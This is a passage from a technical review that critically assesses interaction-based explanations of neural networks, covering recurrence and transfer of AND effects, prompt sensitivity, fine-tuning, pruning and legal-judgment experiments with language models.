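Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They say that the whole network encodes an interaction, rather than particular neurons. They see this as an advantage because interactions transfer between models and, they say, individual neurons do not. But their transfer experiments measure only interactions and don't compare them with neurons. Chen and colleagues, from the same group, cite *Rosetta Neurons*, a 2023 paper by Amil Dravid and others about units that several vision models share.

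The two approaches need not conflict. An AND effect of 3 on "take it easy" correctly describes how the score changes under masking, and a circuit analysis would try to show which parts of the network produce that change. In HarsanyiNet, the effects correspond to internal components by design, because its hidden units are AND interactions. To show the same for an ordinary network, someone would have to find such components, and the matching property gives no reason to expect that they exist.

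### Do the same effects recur on other inputs?

Recurrence is stronger evidence than matching because the algebra does not guarantee recurrence. Li and Zhang reasoned that a set of variables that has a large effect on one input only by accident should seldom have a large effect on the next. They tested this on tabular data, handwritten digits, photographs of faces and three-dimensional scans. For each type of data, they listed the sets that most often had salient effects on inputs of the same category. A list of 30 to 100 sets covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the salient effects on an average input.

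Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with two networks:

| | Faces with glasses (CelebA) | Motorbikes (ShapeNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | PointNet |
| Inputs | 50 photographs | 100 scans |
| Variables | 9 parts of the face | 9 parts of the motorbike |
| Share of salient effects covered by the 100 most frequent | 83.0% | 68.7% |

People had labelled the parts beforehand, so "left eye" was the same variable in every photograph. Without such labels, it would be unclear which effects correspond across inputs.

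These percentages are well above chance. Nine variables have 511 non-empty sets, or 1,022 possible effects counting AND and OR separately, so 100 effects drawn at random would cover about a tenth of the total. But only 90 of the possible effects involve one or two variables, so a list of 100 could include them all. If most salient effects are of low order, such a list would cover most of them, even if the network had learned nothing specific about eyes or wheels. A better control would draw random sets with the same mix of orders as the real ones.

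Li and Zhang also tested whether each set's effect consistently favours or opposes the category. For each set, they took the inputs on which its effect was salient and calculated the share on which the effect had its more common sign. The average share was usually above 0.8. This suggests the signs are fairly consistent, but less so than 0.8 might suggest, because the share can't be lower than 0.5. The share is also automatically 1 for a set that is salient on only one input, although such sets had little weight in the average.

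When they trained networks on data with wrong labels or added noise to the inputs, the effects transferred less well and their signs became less consistent. In another test, they coloured birds blue and backgrounds red, so that colour alone distinguished them. The networks then relied much less on interactions between image patches. The effects still added up to the outputs in all of these networks, so the tests detected differences that cannot be found by checking whether the effects match the outputs.

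### Do different networks share their effects?

Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks that had learned the same task, with the same or different architectures. The share of the first network's salient effects that were also salient in the second was between 0.5 and 0.95, and it was highest when they counted only the first network's strongest effects. For the same number of randomly chosen subsets, the share was usually below 0.05. They drew these from all 2ⁿ subsets, most of which are of medium order, so any two networks that both favour small sets have an advantage in this comparison.

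Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of language models:

- Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B
- Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B

An AND effect counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign in each. Effects of orders one and two were shared most often. Effects of orders eight to ten were so rare that Zhang and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about them.

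They made two choices that probably increased the overlap. They explained the next token that both models rated most likely, so each pair already agreed on the unmasked prompt. They also used an existing method for extracting shared interactions, and the one Chen and colleagues published is designed to favour overlap.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether effects generalise to new data. They split a set of training images in half and trained a VGG-16 classifier on each half. They called an effect of the first network generalisable if the second network had the same salient effect with the same sign. Weighted by strength, more than 70 per cent of first-order effects were generalisable, but only 32.75 per cent of sixth-order effects were. Over all orders, the figures were 42.7 per cent for positive effects and 31.6 per cent for negative effects. More than half of the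 total strength therefore did not recur in a network with the same architecture trained on similar images.

Part of the decline in agreement from low to high orders may be arithmetic, because higher-order effects amplify small irregularities in the outputs. If the two networks' outputs differed by small, independent random amounts, their sixth-order AND effects would typically differ by nearly six times as much as their first-order ones. Agreement would then fall with order even if the two networks were equally similar on all masked inputs.

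By the same arithmetic, purely random errors in the outputs of a ten-variable model would make the total strength of the AND effects greatest at order six, because there are many medium-sized sets and the noise in each effect grows with order. Cheng and colleagues report a similar peak at medium orders for non-generalisable effects, while the strength of generalisable effects declines steadily with order. This similarity supports their view that the non-generalisable effects behave like noise, but the noise could be small differences in the outputs rather than complex patterns that the network has learned.

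### What recurrence can and cannot establish

Networks trained for the same task often respond similarly to the same masked inputs. If their outputs on those inputs were identical, their coefficients would match in every basis. Recurring AND effects therefore show that the networks have learned similar functions, but not that AND triggers describe the networks better than Fourier triggers do. Settling that would require repeating the transfer tests in other bases.

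Whether an effect recurs across networks is also a slightly different question from whether a network computes it. Chen and colleagues trust an effect less if only one network has it, but a network can use a pattern that no other network has. If a classifier has memorised a scratch on one training photograph, the scratch influences its answer, and an explanation that left the scratch out because it doesn't affect other classifiers would be less faithful.

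The group's own results suggest that such differences are common. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, continued training image classifiers until they began to overfit, fitting details of the training data that do not carry over to new data. Complex effects that largely cancelled one another appeared on only some training inputs, which they call confusing samples. Two networks with similar accuracy could have completely different confusing samples. Which samples were confusing depended mainly on the random parameters in the early layers, and much less on the architecture and the later layers. Two similarly accurate networks may therefore reach their answers on these samples in different ways.

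Zhang and colleagues compared the confusing samples with hard samples, those on which the network's loss (its error during training) was highest. The loss does not depend on the decomposition. The two groups overlapped considerably, but each included samples that the other did not.

### Prompt sensitivity and fine-tuning

Another way to judge the effects is to see whether they lead to findings that other methods confirm. Qin and colleagues used them to study how trivial changes to a prompt can alter a language model's answer. For each salient effect, they divided its change between two prompts by the average of its absolute values on those prompts. The result is 0 if the effect does not change and 2 if it vanishes or reverses its sign. In one example, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which gives 0.03.

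Average scores for the 50 open models tested ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest average is high, since a model would score about 1.27 if every effect kept its sign but changed by a factor of 4.5. Scores were lower for larger models, for models tuned to follow instructions, and for prompts with worked examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, scored higher than ordinary ones.

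Qin and colleagues checked their measure against output consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to different versions of the prompt. Models with more stable effects tended to give more consistent answers. Output consistency does not depend on the decomposition, and this result supports the overall ranking, but it does not test the claim that models become more stable mainly because their low-order effects do. High-order effects also amplify any small change in the outputs, so one would expect them to be the least stable anyway.

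*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, further training on example answers) tracks the effects in several language models during fine-tuning. Most of the effects that disappeared did so within about the first 1,000 steps. They were mainly of high order, summed to nearly zero and almost never appeared in a second language model. Later training added many new effects of a similar kind as the gap between training loss and test loss widened.

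That gap is a standard sign of overfitting and does not depend on the decomposition. But many things change steadily as training continues, so the correlation is only modest evidence that the new effects cause the overfitting. The paper proposes using the effects to decide when to stop training. The test loss takes much less computation to measure, so the effects would be worth computing for this purpose only if they gave a better or earlier warning.

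The same paper tries to show that the effects preserved throughout fine-tuning form the "backbone" of the model's predictions. It adds up one type of effect at a time, converts the total into a probability and measures the resulting loss. The preserved effects give a lower loss than the removed ones. However, effects that cancel have a total near 0 on the log-odds scale, and therefore a probability near one half, whatever they represent. The removed effects were therefore bound to do badly on this test, and the result adds little to the earlier observation that they cancel.

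### Pruning

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* studies what happens to the effects when researchers delete parameters from a network. In its main experiment, on two image classifiers with ten possible classes, the damage came in stages:

| | Light pruning | Heavier pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters removed, ResNet-56 | up to 14.6% | 39.7% |
| Parameters removed, VGG-19 | up to 59.8% | 77.4% |
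| Accuracy | about 92% | about 10% |
| Strength of effects of orders 1–3 that survived | about 82% | about 10% |
| Strength of higher-order effects that survived | about 30% | about 1% |

Pruning beyond this made little difference. The paper reports a similar pattern across twelve networks, including four language models. Removing one part of a network eliminated more low-order effects when it caused a large rise in test loss than when it caused a small one.

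The paper calls the loss of low-order effects the "direct cause" of the decline, which goes beyond the evidence. Accuracy and the effects both depend on the network's outputs, so once a classifier is guessing at random among ten classes, most of its original effects are bound to have changed. After light pruning, however, most of the high-order effects changed sign or disappeared while accuracy stayed the same, so correct classification evidently did not require those particular effects.

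A preliminary follow-up comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers trained two networks together and penalised interactions that did not transfer between them. The networks kept their performance under heavier pruning. Performance is an independent measure, and the researchers changed the effects deliberately instead of observing them. To attribute the benefit to interactions, they would also need to compare this penalty with other ways of making two networks agree during training.

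### Legal judgments

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (Zhang, 2024) examined four language models, two of them specialised in law. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases from each case as variables. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden. A description of another person's actions, for example, was forbidden. An AND effect counted as reliable if it involved at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. Each OR effect was split equally among its phrases. By this measure, more than half of the models' interactions were unreliable, even when the judgment was correct.

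In one case, Andy bites Charlie, and Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The model SaulLM-7B correctly gives "Assault" as the judgment on Andy. The phrase "with a shovel" has an effect of +0.93 on that answer and "death" has one of −1.04, although both concern Bob. Only 41.5 per cent of the total strength of the effects is reliable.

The labels come from people who know the law, and they let us say that an effect is wrong as well as large. But they don't show whether the model relies on the effect when it reads the whole case. The AND effect of "with a shovel" describes what happens when the other nine phrases are masked. The measure also adds up absolute values, so the shovel and the death contribute 1.97 to the unreliable strength, although together they change the score by only −0.11. Deleting "with a shovel" from the full text and running the model again would show how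 much the phrase matters in the case as written.

Zhang also argues that the predominance of low-order effects casts doubt on whether language models can reason in long chains. This doesn't follow, because the order of an effect is the number of input phrases that jointly influence one output, not the number of steps the model takes. A model can take many steps to reason about a single phrase.

A second case is a more direct check. Two men rob Andy, a judge, and SaulLM gives the judgment "Robbery". When Zhang changed Andy's occupation to "a volunteer", the model's answer became "Not mentioned". The answer stayed "Robbery" for "a lawyer" and "a policeman" but changed for "a programmer". The AND effect of the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer.

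Here the model's answers to unmasked texts confirm that the occupation matters, as the effects suggested. They don't show that its influence depends on that particular group of three phrases. A researcher could have found this bias by changing the occupation and reading the answers, without calculating any interactions, although the effects may help researchers choose which words to change.
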